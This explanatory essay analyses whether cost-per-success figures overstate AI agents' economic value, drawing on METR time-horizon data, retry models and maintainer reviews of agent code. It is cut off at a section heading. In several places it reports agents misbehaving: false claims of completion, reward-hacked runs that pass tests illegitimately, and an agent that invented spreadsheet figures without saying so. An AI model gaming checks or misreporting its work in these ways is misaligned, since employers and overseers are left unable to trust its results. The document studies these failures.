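# Does cost per success overstate how well AI agents can replace workers?

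## What a cost per success measures

An AI agent is a system built around a large language model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. A person gives it an instruction, such as a request to fix a bug in a program, and the agent opens files, runs commands and reads the results until it stops. Whoever runs the agent pays for the computing, usually by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. The attempt cost is the amount paid for one run, whether or not the run succeeds.

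Agents often fail, and the same agent can fail a task on one run and complete it on the next, because language models generate text partly at random. Researchers therefore run an agent several times and report a success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated standard, which is usually a set of automatic tests. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran each agent about eight times on each of 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They also timed skilled professionals on most of the same tasks. Multiplying those times by a wage gives a human cost in dollars to compare with the agent's.

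An agent's attempt at a task usually costs much less than a person's. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an agent cost $0.94 or $2.39 per attempt, depending on its model. But an employer who wants a finished task also pays for the failed attempts. The usual way to include them is to divide the cost per attempt by the success rate.

### Deriving the figure

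Let C be the attempt cost and R the success rate on some task, and suppose that someone reruns the agent after every failure until it succeeds. Call the expected number of attempts N. One attempt always takes place. With probability 1 − R it fails, and since a fresh attempt has the same chance as the last, there are again N attempts to expect. So N = 1 + (1 − R)N, which gives N = 1/R. Each attempt costs C, and the expected bill for one success, the cost per success, is

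v = C / R.

In an invented example, a task takes a professional four hours at $150 an hour, for a total of $600. An agent costs $18 per attempt and succeeds half the time. It needs two attempts on average, so its cost per success is $18 / 0.5 = $36. The cost ratio is $36 / $600 = 6%.

The $18 is a typical cost for a long task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models on 77 tasks with a limit of three hours each. The models' average cost per task ranged from $3.71 to $397, and four models fell between $17 and $19. These are list prices without the discount for text that an agent sends repeatedly, so real bills could be lower. The success rate of one half is optimistic, because only the model that cost $397 per task came near it. GLM-5.3, one of the four models that cost about $18, solved 15.6% of the tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*,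 Ord found moderate evidence in METR's data that the best agents are becoming more expensive relative to people, but other analysts interpret METR's data differently.

At a ratio of 6%, the agent's success rate would have to fall to 3% before its cost per success reached the professional's $600. By this measure, an employer should then be indifferent between a professional who finishes the task in an afternoon and an agent that fails about 32 times for every success. Few employers would be, mostly because of costs that C / R does not include.

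### The cost-of-pass paper

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the ratio formally. The definition starts from the economics of production frontiers, which concerns the lowest cost at which any available producer can make a given output. Here the producer is a model m and the output is a correct answer to a problem p. The cost-of-pass is v(m, p) = C(m, p) / R(m, p), and it is infinite for a model that never gets the problem right.

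To compare models with people, the paper estimates what an expert would charge. A problem from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, takes an expert about 12 minutes at $45 to $100 an hour, or $9 to $20. A question from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, takes about 35 minutes at $100 an hour, or $58. The paper uses the upper figure in each case and assumes that a qualified expert is right nearly every time, so it treats the fee as the expert's cost per success. For each problem, the frontier cost-of-pass is the lowest cost per success among the models and the expert.

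That last step matters for reading the results, which concern models from 2024 and early 2025, far weaker than today's. With OpenAI's o3-mini available, the average frontier cost of an AIME problem was $2.03, against $20 for the expert alone. With o1, it was $8.07 for a GPQA question, against $58. Both averages include the expert's fees as well as the cost of running the model. A single try by o3-mini cost about two cents and was right 77% of the time, so dividing its average cost by its success rate gives roughly three cents per success. Nearly all of the other two dollars is the expert's $20 fee on the roughly one problem in ten that the model failed in all eight of its tries. The three-cent figure leaves out the cost of finishing the problems the model can't solve, which the $2.03 figure includes.

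Savings were smaller on the test that most resembled agent work. Erol and colleagues tested models on 16 customer-service tasks that required using tools and dealing with a user. They estimated the human cost at $2.06 per task. Using the best single model, with a human expert as fallback, lowered the cost to $1.22.

In the paper's appendix, Erol and colleagues list what the figures omit: the cost of checking answers, waiting time, charges for tools, losses from failed attempts, and tasks shared between people and models. They also note that v is an average, so two agents with the same cost per success can carry quite different risks. They argue that users can add the missing costs to C, which seems right, but the published comparisons do not include them.

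In an appendix experiment, Erol and colleagues told a small model to answer the GPQA questions at random. With four options, it should be right a quarter of the time, so its cost-of-pass is four times the cost of one guess. That came to $0.00021 per correct answer, about 1/38,000 of the $8.07 achieved with o1. Nobody would pay for these guesses, because a buyer who doesn't already know the answers can't tell which ones are correct.

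### What has to be true for the formula to hold

The guesser's low score depends on somebody recognising success at no cost. "Retry until it works" is useful advice only to someone who can tell when it has worked. On a benchmark an automatic test does this almost for free, but plenty of office work has no such test, and the agent's own word is a poor substitute. In the runs by Li and colleagues, 92% of the agents' claims to have finished came from runs that never passed. (That number is somewhat inflated, since the software sent an agent back to work after each false claim and a failing run could pile up dozens.)

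Cost per success also depends on how success is defined. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), one run of Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.63, but the cost per solved task was $2.67 when a task counted as solved only if the agent passed it in all three trials.

Using C / R also means assuming that failures are harmless, because it includes only the $18 spent on a failed attempt. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports completion rates and harmful side effects for agents on 690 workplace tasks. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of them at $0.355 per task, or about 36 cents per success. That figure doesn't include any harm from the wrong actions the agent took on 1.9% of the tasks, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

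The derivation above assumes that retries are independent and have the same chance of success each time. This may be a fair approximation for a single fixed task, but it can be wrong when R is an average over many tasks, as a benchmark score normally is. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which half the tasks have a success probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. The overall rate is 50%, so a single round of attempts costs 2C per success. After one failure, nine in ten of the remaining tasks are hard ones. A second attempt raises completion only to 59%, and the cost per completed task rises to about 2.5C. If every task had a success probability of 0.5, the second attempt would raise completion to 75% and the cost would stay at 2C. Retrying until every task is done takes an average of 5.6 attempts per task in the mixed case, compared with two in the uniform case.

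Recorded runs show the same pattern. Huang replayed one coding agent's attempts at 500 tasks and found that allowing four attempts instead of one raised completion from 59.7% to 70.0%, but also raised the cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32. The fourth attempt cost about $10 for each task it added. The $36 figure in the invented case is therefore right only if "succeeds half the time" means half the time on each task. If it means the agent can complete only half of the tasks, getting all the work done would cost more than $36 per task.

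The formula also assumes that the task has already been specified. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a written instruction is the agent's only specification, and another model reviewed each instruction to make sure it contained enough information to satisfy the grader. That is sensible for a benchmark, but in a firm somebody has to find out what the client wants and write it down, and neither C nor R includes those hours.

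The wage side also has gaps, which make people look cheaper than they are. Kwa and colleagues based their human times only on successful runs. Of 558 runs by professionals on the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. An employer also pays for the hours spent on failed runs, so the human cost should include them, just as C / R includes an agent's failed attempts. Human speed also varies with familiarity. On repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At the same hourly rate, a repair that costs $600 when a maintainer does it would cost $3,000 or more when a contractor does. A cost ratio can therefore err in either direction, and determining which requires evidence on both agent and human costs.

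### Cheaper per success, cheaper in full, able to replace

Discussions of automation often conflate three claims: that an agent is cheaper per success, that it is cheaper in full, and that it can replace the worker. The invented agent is much cheaper per success, at $36 against $600. To be cheaper in full, it must still cost less when the cost of each accepted task includes checking, repairs, supervision and undetected errors. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) bases a model of the firm on a similar comparison, in which moving a task from a person to an AI agent saves money only when the agent's cost, adjusted for the risk of errors and other losses, is below the person's. The model is purely theoretical, so it helps identify which costs to count but does not show whether agents are cheaper in practice.

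The option with the lower full cost may not be the best choice, because the value of a finished task also matters. *UpBench* (2025) compares an agent alone, an agent with human help and a person alone by expected value minus cost. The agent alone does best when a success is worth little, and the more reliable options overtake it as that value rises. Suppose that in the invented case there is time for only one attempt, and the professional always succeeds. The agent's expected value minus cost is then half the task's value minus $18, and the professional's is the full value minus $600. The professional is the better choice for any task worth more than $1,164, despite costing more than 16 times as much per success.

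Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily one input replaces another. Here, it is the percentage by which the amount of agent work per hour of labour rises when agents become 1% cheaper relative to labour. If the relative price of agents falls by 10%, this ratio rises by roughly 20% with an elasticity of 2, and by roughly 5% with an elasticity of 0.5. If the elasticity is above one, the two inputs are gross substitutes, and the input that became cheaper takes a growing share of spending. If it is below one, they are gross complements, and that input's share shrinks.

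A price ratio contains no information about that response. The flour a baker uses in an hour may cost less than the baker's hourly wage, but that doesn't mean flour can replace bakers. The analogy is imperfect, because flour is an ingredient, whereas the agent and the professional both deliver the finished task. If their outputs really are interchangeable, the cheaper producer should get the whole task, as happens in the simplest version of Banerjee and colleagues' model. But the comparison assumes they are interchangeable, and dividing $36 by $600 does not confirm that assumption.

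There is also no obvious estimate of the elasticity between AI and labour to use. This elasticity is the pivotal parameter in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing economies. The paper cites a US estimate of 0.5 to 0.7, but that estimate is for traditional capital such as machinery, and the paper warns that it is not specific to AI.

Jobs consist of many interdependent tasks. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the gain from automating one step depends on whether AI can also do the neighbouring steps in the same block of work. An agent that does one step for $36 may save little if a person must prepare its input and handle its output. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish four stages: a job's exposure to AI, a firm's adoption of it, the reassignment of a task, and a change in employment. A cost ratio for one task bears mainly on reassignment.

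## Failed attempts: how they are counted and how they grow with task length

The $36 in the invented example is based on an agent that succeeds half the time on a four-hour task. On a two-day task, the same agent would probably fail more often, so each success would take more attempts, and each attempt would cost more. How fast the cost grows depends on how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Most of the evidence comes from METR, and analysts have reached opposite conclusions about cost from the same data.

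### METR's time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is measured. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then runs the agent six independent times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability. The agent in the invented example has a 50% horizon of four hours, at least for tasks of that kind. It would probably finish such a task in much less than four hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

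Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, in an early version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By January 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, 4 hours 50 minutes according to the podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards with a horizon of about 12 hours, though *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 could already do most of METR's test tasks. Few of the tasks were very long, and for those METR often had to guess how long a person would take.

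Since May 2026 METR has warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, reports METR's current estimate that horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The strongest models of late 2026 are probably past the 16-hour limit, so their horizons are uncertain.

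Horizons also depend on how METR times people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the professionals' failed attempts made horizons 28% to 47% longer, because the hours per human success then include the time spent on failures too.

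These figures cover only software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks could have a horizon of minutes on some other kind of work.

### What an attempt costs near the horizon

Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the agent's 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon. METR had not published this figure, so he calculated it from METR's chart of horizon against budget for several models, dividing budget by horizon at various points on each model's curve. METR had run each model once with a large budget. To find the horizon at a smaller budget, it counted every run still unfinished at that budget as a failure.

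At their cheapest points, Grok 4 cost $0.40 per hour of human work and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a software engineer. Costs rose steeply as models approached the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 went from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. The $0.40 and $350 figures come from different models at different points on their cost curves, so they don't show a trend over time. Ord's evidence for rising costs is a correlation across models, with longer-horizon models tending to have higher hourly costs. He cautioned that the sample was small and that METR had estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from the price of o1, which could make them look several times too expensive.

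A 2026 reply to Ord instead uses the costs of individual runs, estimated from token counts and list prices. For each model, the reply compares the agent's cost with the human cost on tasks that the model completed and whose length was between 0.79 and 1.29 times the model's horizon. The agent's cost was typically about 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend from older models to newer ones.

Ord's method gives much higher figures mainly because it divides a budget large enough to pay for very long tasks by a horizon of two hours or less. METR fits the horizon to results on tasks of all lengths, so successes on very long tasks raise it. For GPT-5, once the budget passed $10, most of the further gain came from tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours. Its successful runs on one-to-two-hour tasks had a median cost of only $1.29. The reply calculates that Ord's method overstates the median hourly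 cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

For an employer with a task near the agent's horizon, the reply's figures are more useful, because the employer pays for the tokens an agent uses, not the maximum it was allowed to use. Ord's figures come closer to showing how much someone must be prepared to spend to get the headline horizon. The reply offers some contrary evidence on that question too. It recalculates horizons, counting a success only if the agent stayed under a fixed fraction of the human cost. If heavy spending had driven the growth in horizons, a tight limit should have slowed it, but horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months whether the limit was a quarter of the human cost, a thirty-second of it, or there was no limit.

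According to a related argument, total spending can rise without agents becoming less competitive. An eight-hour task costs more than a one-hour task whoever does it. If an agent's bill and a person's bill both rise eightfold, the ratio of agent cost to human cost stays the same, and only a rise in that ratio brings agents closer to being uneconomic. The argument's author suspects that most progress in 2025 came from agents completing larger tasks at a similar ratio, but the accompanying graphs use invented data, so the argument is more a way to frame the question than an answer to it.

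### What filtering on success leaves out

The 3% figure covers successful runs only. At a 50% horizon an agent fails about once for every success, and somebody pays for the failures. Let c be the average cost of a successful run, f the average cost of a failed run and R the success rate. Each success comes with (1 − R)/R failures on average, so

cost per success = c + f(1 − R)/R.

When failed and successful runs cost the same, this reduces to the earlier formula, attempt cost divided by success rate. The invented agent's successful run costs $18, or 3% of the professional's $600. Adding one failed run at the same price brings the total to $36, or 6%. But a stuck agent may keep working until it reaches a limit. If failed runs cost three times as much as successful ones, the cost per success is $18 + $54 = $72, or 12%.

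Filtering also changes which tasks are in the sample. Among tasks that take a person two hours, agents tend to succeed on the ones that are easy for them, which probably also need fewer tokens. The reply's author acknowledges this and so puts more weight on the trend than on the level.

The reply's appendix repeats the analysis with failed attempts included. The median ratio hardly changes for most models. It rises for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs cost a lot, but there is still no upward trend, and costs stay below the human level. This is good evidence that leaving out failures does not hide a steep rise in cost, but weaker evidence of what a success costs. The median cost per attempt still has to be divided by the success rate to estimate the cost per success, and the median barely reflects the occasional very expensive run, which the employer also has to pay for. Even so, the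 ratio would have to be many times higher before computing costs alone made an agent uneconomic on tasks near its horizon.

### Retrying requires someone to identify the failures

The reply is that, because the cost ratio is low, firms can limit what they spend on each attempt, retry the failures they have identified, and still automate at a profit. The arithmetic is right provided the failures have been identified. An automatic scorer identifies most failures on METR's tasks, but it misses some. METR therefore also searches for reward hacks, runs that obtain a passing score without properly doing the task. It flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual inspection, and several people then review the flagged runs. According to Metavert, METR found that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

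A firm that relied on the score would have stopped retrying at that point and used the output. To avoid this, it needs a better test or a person who can judge the work. If it needs a person, that person has to inspect every attempt, and each inspection may cost more than the attempt did. The section "What it costs to check an agent's work" covers that expense. The calculations in the rest of this section assume that checking is free and catches every failure, so they give the lowest possible cost of retrying.

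### How retries grow with task length

In an earlier analysis, from 2025, Ord proposed that agents fail in roughly the way that radioactive atoms decay. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, however far it has got. If T is its 50% horizon, it gets through T hours' worth of work with probability one half. To complete a task of length 2T it must get through two such stretches, which has probability one quarter. For a task that takes a person t hours, the success rate and the expected number of attempts are

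R(t) = 2^(−t/T) and N(t) = 2^(t/T).

The professional's fee grows in proportion to the task length t, and so does the cost of one attempt if the agent uses tokens at a steady rate. But the number of attempts needed grows exponentially, so beyond some length the agent must cost more than the professional. The invented agent has a horizon of four hours, and each attempt costs $4.50 per hour of human work. An eight-hour task would take four attempts at $36 each, or $144, which is 12% of the professional's $1,200. A 16-hour task would take 16 attempts at $72 each, or $1,152, which is 48% of the professional's $2,400. The costs are equal at about 20 hours, five times the horizon. At 24 hours, the agent would cost $6,912, almost twice as much as the professional.

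This result depends heavily on the failure rate staying constant. Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long parts last before they fail. It adds a parameter κ that lets the failure rate change as the work goes on:

R(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ) and N(t) = 2^((t/T)^κ).

With κ = 1, this is Ord's model. With κ below 1, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. Hamilton estimated κ at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. With κ = 0.7, the invented agent needs about 6.2 attempts at a 16-hour task instead of 16. The cost falls from $1,152 to about $450, and the break-even length rises from 20 hours to about 40.

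The two curves fit the data about equally well, and Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right. The curves differ most on tasks much longer than the horizon, where there are very few measurements.

One forum author built a model of agent costs on both curves. All its parameters are assumptions: a horizon of five hours, $0.22 for each step the agent takes, 80 steps per hour of human work, a wage of $150 an hour, and κ = 0.7 for the declining rate. These are its costs per success without any checking:

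| Task length | Professional | Agent, constant failure rate | Agent, declining failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $600 | $123 | $127 |
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $427 | $369 |
| 16 hours | $2,400 | $2,588 | $1,346 |
| 24 hours | $3,600 | $11,767 | $3,375 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | about $180,000 | $13,744 |

For tasks of up to about eight hours, the choice of curve makes little difference, and the agent is much cheaper than the professional under both. At 40 hours, the two estimates differ by a factor of 13, but the agent costs more than the professional in both.

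The forum model's prices are also rather high. At $17.60 per hour of human work, an attempt costs 12% of the wage, four times the 3% in the reply to Ord. With a constant failure rate, halving the price of an attempt extends the break-even length by one horizon, because the agent can afford twice as many attempts. Cutting the model's price to $4.50 an hour would move its break-even point from about 15 hours to about 25. Doubling the horizon would double the break-even length at any price. The model's five-hour horizon matches Claude Opus 4.5. With a 12-hour horizon and the original prices, the break-even length would be about 37 hours.

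*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives reasons to doubt both curves. Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems rose steadily with the logarithm of the time the tasks take people, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A constant failure rate cannot produce that flat stretch. Under Ord's model, an agent with a 30-minute horizon should complete about 95% of two-minute tasks, but Fithian found these about as hard as 30-minute tasks.

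METR's logistic curve gives still fewer retries on long tasks. The odds of success fall as a power of task length, so the expected number of attempts is 1 + (t/T)^b, where t is the task length, T is the horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. If b is 1, a value chosen here for illustration, a task eight times as long as the horizon takes nine attempts on average, compared with about 20 under Hamilton's curve at κ = 0.7 and 256 under Ord's. Estimates of the cost of week-long tasks that are extrapolated from shorter ones therefore depend mostly on the choice of formula.

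### Splitting a long task

One way to reduce the cost of failures is to divide a long task into shorter ones. With a constant failure rate, a 16-hour task would cost the invented agent $1,152 to complete in one piece. Four four-hour tasks would cost $36 each, or $144 in all. The agent would still make mistakes at the same rate per hour's worth of work, but each mistake would be caught sooner, so a failure would mean repeating four hours' worth of work instead of 16.

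Splitting therefore helps only if someone can tell whether each piece is right when it is finished. Without such checks, all four pieces come out right one time in 16, the same as for the undivided task. If the failure rate declines as Hamilton suggests, unchecked splitting lowers the chance of success, because each fresh start returns the agent to the high failure rate at the beginning of a task. With κ = 0.7, the agent completes the undivided task 16% of the time but gets all four separate pieces right only 6% of the time. With a free check after every piece, splitting is still cheaper, at $144 compared with about $450 for the undivided task.

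Not all work divides this easily. METR counts a task as long only if it can't be trivially split, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical example of a several-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. To split such work, a person would have to plan the pieces and pass that knowledge along. In an earlier version of the forum model, the author estimated that dividing a 24-hour task into four to eight pieces would reduce the agent's cost from 4.3 times the human cost to between one and two times, which still leaves the agent no cheaper than the person.

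### Why a pooled success rate misleads

The calculations so far assume that all tasks of the same length are equally hard for the agent. Suppose instead that it succeeds 95% of the time on half of an employer's four-hour tasks and 5% of the time on the other half. An easy task then takes 1/0.95 = 1.05 attempts on average, and a hard one takes 1/0.05 = 20. The average over all tasks is about 10.5 attempts, rather than the two implied by the pooled success rate of 50%. At $18 per attempt, the cost per completed task is $189, or 32% of the professional's fee instead of 6%.

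Huang's example, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, was a milder case of the same effect. Whenever success rates differ between tasks, the average number of attempts needed is higher than one divided by the average success rate, because the number of attempts rises steeply as a success rate approaches zero. If the hard tasks are impossible, the average is infinite, even though the pooled rate is close to 50%.

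In the 95% and 5% case, the agent is still cheaper than the professional even on the hard tasks, since twenty attempts cost $360 and the professional costs $600. But 19 of the 20 outputs are wrong, and someone has to reject them.

Differences in difficulty between tasks could also explain Hamilton's declining failure rate. Suppose an agent has a failure rate that stays constant throughout each task, but its horizon is 16 hours on half of the tasks and two hours on the rest. As tasks get longer, its remaining successes come almost entirely from the easier half, where success falls slowly, so the pooled curve flattens even though the failure rate on each task is constant. On 16-hour tasks the pooled success rate would be 25%, which suggests four attempts per task, but the easier half would need two on average and the harder half 256. The gentler curve therefore implies that retrying takes fewer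 attempts only if it reflects how agents behave on a given task, which data pooled over tasks can't establish.

### How consistent agents are across runs

Repeated runs of the same tasks can show how much an agent's success rate varies from task to task. The clearest published figures are for GPT-5, whose horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Succeeding half the time therefore meant something between an even chance on every task and certain success on half of them.

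Suppose that 90 tasks like the invented one divide in the same way, and that the agent has a 50% chance of completing each of the 30 tasks with mixed results on any attempt. The first round of attempts costs $1,620 and completes 45 tasks, at $36 each. Retrying the 45 failures costs $810 and completes seven or eight more, at $108 each. The third round costs $180 per additional success, the fourth $324 and the fifth $612, which is more than the professional charges. An employer who stops after four rounds and gives the remaining tasks, about 32, to the professional pays about $254 per finished task. That is well under $600, but seven times the cost per success calculated from the pooled rate.

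GPT-5 may have had a small chance of completing some of the tasks it always failed. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of success will fail six runs in a row more than half the time, so six runs are too few to show whether a task is impossible for it. At $18 an attempt, a task with those odds would cost $180 per success, so further retries would be worth paying for, whereas on an impossible task they would be wasted.

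Two results from the previous section also show failures concentrating on particular tasks. The coding agent in Huang's replay completed 70% of tasks within four attempts, but would have completed 97% if it had had the same chance of success on every task. o3-mini failed all eight tries on about one in ten of the competition problems that Erol and colleagues gave it. With an equal chance of success on every problem, that would have happened on fewer than one in 100,000. Both systems are older or weaker than the best agents of late 2026, and repeated-run data for the newest agents are scarce.

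More recent figures from inside OpenAI support the same conclusion, although they compare kinds of task rather than repeated runs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed on 79% of checks on training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involve writing code for inference, the process of running a trained model. The pooled rate of 46% implies 2.2 attempts per success. The separate rates imply 1.3 attempts for the checks and 4 for the inference code, and even these figures will be too low if tasks within each group differ.

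OpenAI's results at a stricter standard suggest that tasks vary widely in difficulty. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success with one extrapolated from benchmarks, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. If the failure rate were constant, agents that complete 80% of 12-minute tasks would complete less than 4% of three-hour tasks, far below the 46% that OpenAI reports for tasks of about that length. A mix of tasks would fit much better, with some long ones that agents nearly always complete and some short ones that they seldom complete. Naam also discusses an objection about impossible tasks, which would count as failures however good the agent was.

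If an employer could recognise such tasks in advance, it could send them straight to a professional and avoid paying for the retries. The reply to Ord raises the possibility of predicting which tasks an agent will complete, but calls it speculative. Task length is the easiest thing to predict from, but GPT-5 always completed some tasks and never completed others of similar length.

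## Whether a passed test is work an employer would accept

Most of the calculations so far use an automatic test to decide whether an attempt succeeded. Employers instead judge whether they can use the work. If many outputs pass the test but employers can't use them, the calculated success rate is too high and the cost per success too low.

### When maintainers review the changes

In March 2026, METR measured this gap on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent proposes a change to a project's code, and automatic tests determine whether it solves the problem. In the projects themselves, maintainers review each proposed change and either merge it into the shared code or ask for revisions. METR had four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects review 296 AI-generated changes, most of which had passed the tests.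 The changes covered 95 problems and came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. Nobody told them which changes came from AI, though they may have guessed from the style or recognised an old human change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so part of any rejection rate reflects the reviewers' inconsistency. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

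After adjusting for inconsistent reviewers, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The models passed the tests on about 56% of problems on average, so the maintainers would have accepted about 21% of their attempts, or a little over 30% after the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

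The unadjusted figure is the better guide to how often a particular reviewer will accept an agent's work, but the adjusted figure is better for comparing agents with people, because the same reviewer would also reject some of the people's work. Even the adjusted comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because they submitted first drafts, while human developers usually revise their changes in response to comments before a project merges them.

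The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the change didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its rejected changes failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly by writing better code, and GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality. Objections to style don't explain the whole gap, though. When METR also counted as accepted any changes that the maintainers judged more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

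METR acknowledges several limitations in the study. It covers one benchmark and one agent program. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, and the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks. But METR also helped the agents by asking maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require. The adjusted gap varied from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest, so the 24-point gap can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks. The study also doesn't show whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose faster than acceptance rates across the five models, but the difference mostly disappeared when METR left out GPT-5, the one model that was not the best available at its release.

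Tests can also reject good work. METR found this on only one of 27 problems it checked, but other benchmarks are worse. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the harder benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed.

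### What a lower acceptance rate does to cost

The invented agent costs $18 per attempt and succeeds half the time. Suppose "succeeds" means passing the tests, and the employer would accept half of the outputs that pass. Then 25% of attempts produce work the employer would accept, and each accepted output costs $18 / 0.25 = $72 instead of $36. The cost doubles, but only from 6% to 12% of the professional's $600.

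The larger effect is on the people who have to review the outputs. The agent makes four attempts for each output the employer accepts. Two fail the tests, which cost almost nothing to run. The other two pass, but only one is good enough, and someone has to examine them to find out which. An hour of that work costs $150 at the professional's rate, more than the cost of eight attempts by the agent. The faulty output may need repair, and if the reviewer misses the fault, the employer pays for it later.

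Halving the acceptance rate may also be too mild an assumption for long tasks. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers, and put the overstatement at roughly sevenfold. If the invented agent's four-hour horizon shrank by a factor of seven, a four-hour task would take eight attempts and cost $144 on the previous section's curve where success falls most slowly. With a constant failure rate, it would take 128 attempts and cost $2,304. The benchmark's tasks are mostly too short to show which estimate is closer to the truth, and METR warns that its horizon estimates are unstable for the same reason.

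### People and agents on the same office tasks

Software has unusually good tests. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* covers more kinds of work, with 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, administration, writing and design. The researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each task and ran four agents on all 16. They recorded screens and actions to compare how the freelancers and agents worked, and used programs to score each result against checkpoints. The freelancers scored 84.6% on average, and the agents scored between 34.5% and 53.0%.

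The study's costs per attempt are averages over all the tasks, including those an agent failed, and the researchers could estimate them for only two of the four agents. Dividing by the scores gives a rough cost per success:

| Worker | Cost per attempt | Score | Cost divided by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer | $24.79 | 84.6% | $29.30 |
| OpenHands with GPT-4o | $0.94 | 34.5% | $2.72 |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | $2.39 | 50.3% | $4.75 |

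The cheaper agent's cost rises from 4% of the human cost to 9%, and the other agent's rises from 10% to 16%. Since some checkpoints reward partial progress, the share of tasks each agent finished correctly was probably lower than its score, so its true cost per finished task was probably higher than these figures. Even so, both agents would remain much cheaper than the freelancers on computing costs alone.

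Some of the failures looked like finished work. One agent couldn't extract the figures from scanned bills, so it invented plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. A reviewer would have to check the bills to discover this. Another agent had trouble reading the company reports it had been given and searched for replacements online. In data analysis, agents made calculation errors in 37.5% of cases, often because they had misunderstood the instructions, and the researchers note that such errors are hard to detect. These agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, and current models read documents much better, but the failures show that an output's appearance is a poor guide to whether an employer can use it.

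Freelancers could use AI too. Those who used it for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, and those who handed it whole tasks worked 17.7% slower, partly because they spent time checking and debugging. The evidence for the slowdown is weak because the study's percentages imply that only about three people handed over whole tasks. The section "What AI-assisted work has cost in practice" covers larger trials.

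### Freelance projects judged by a client's standard

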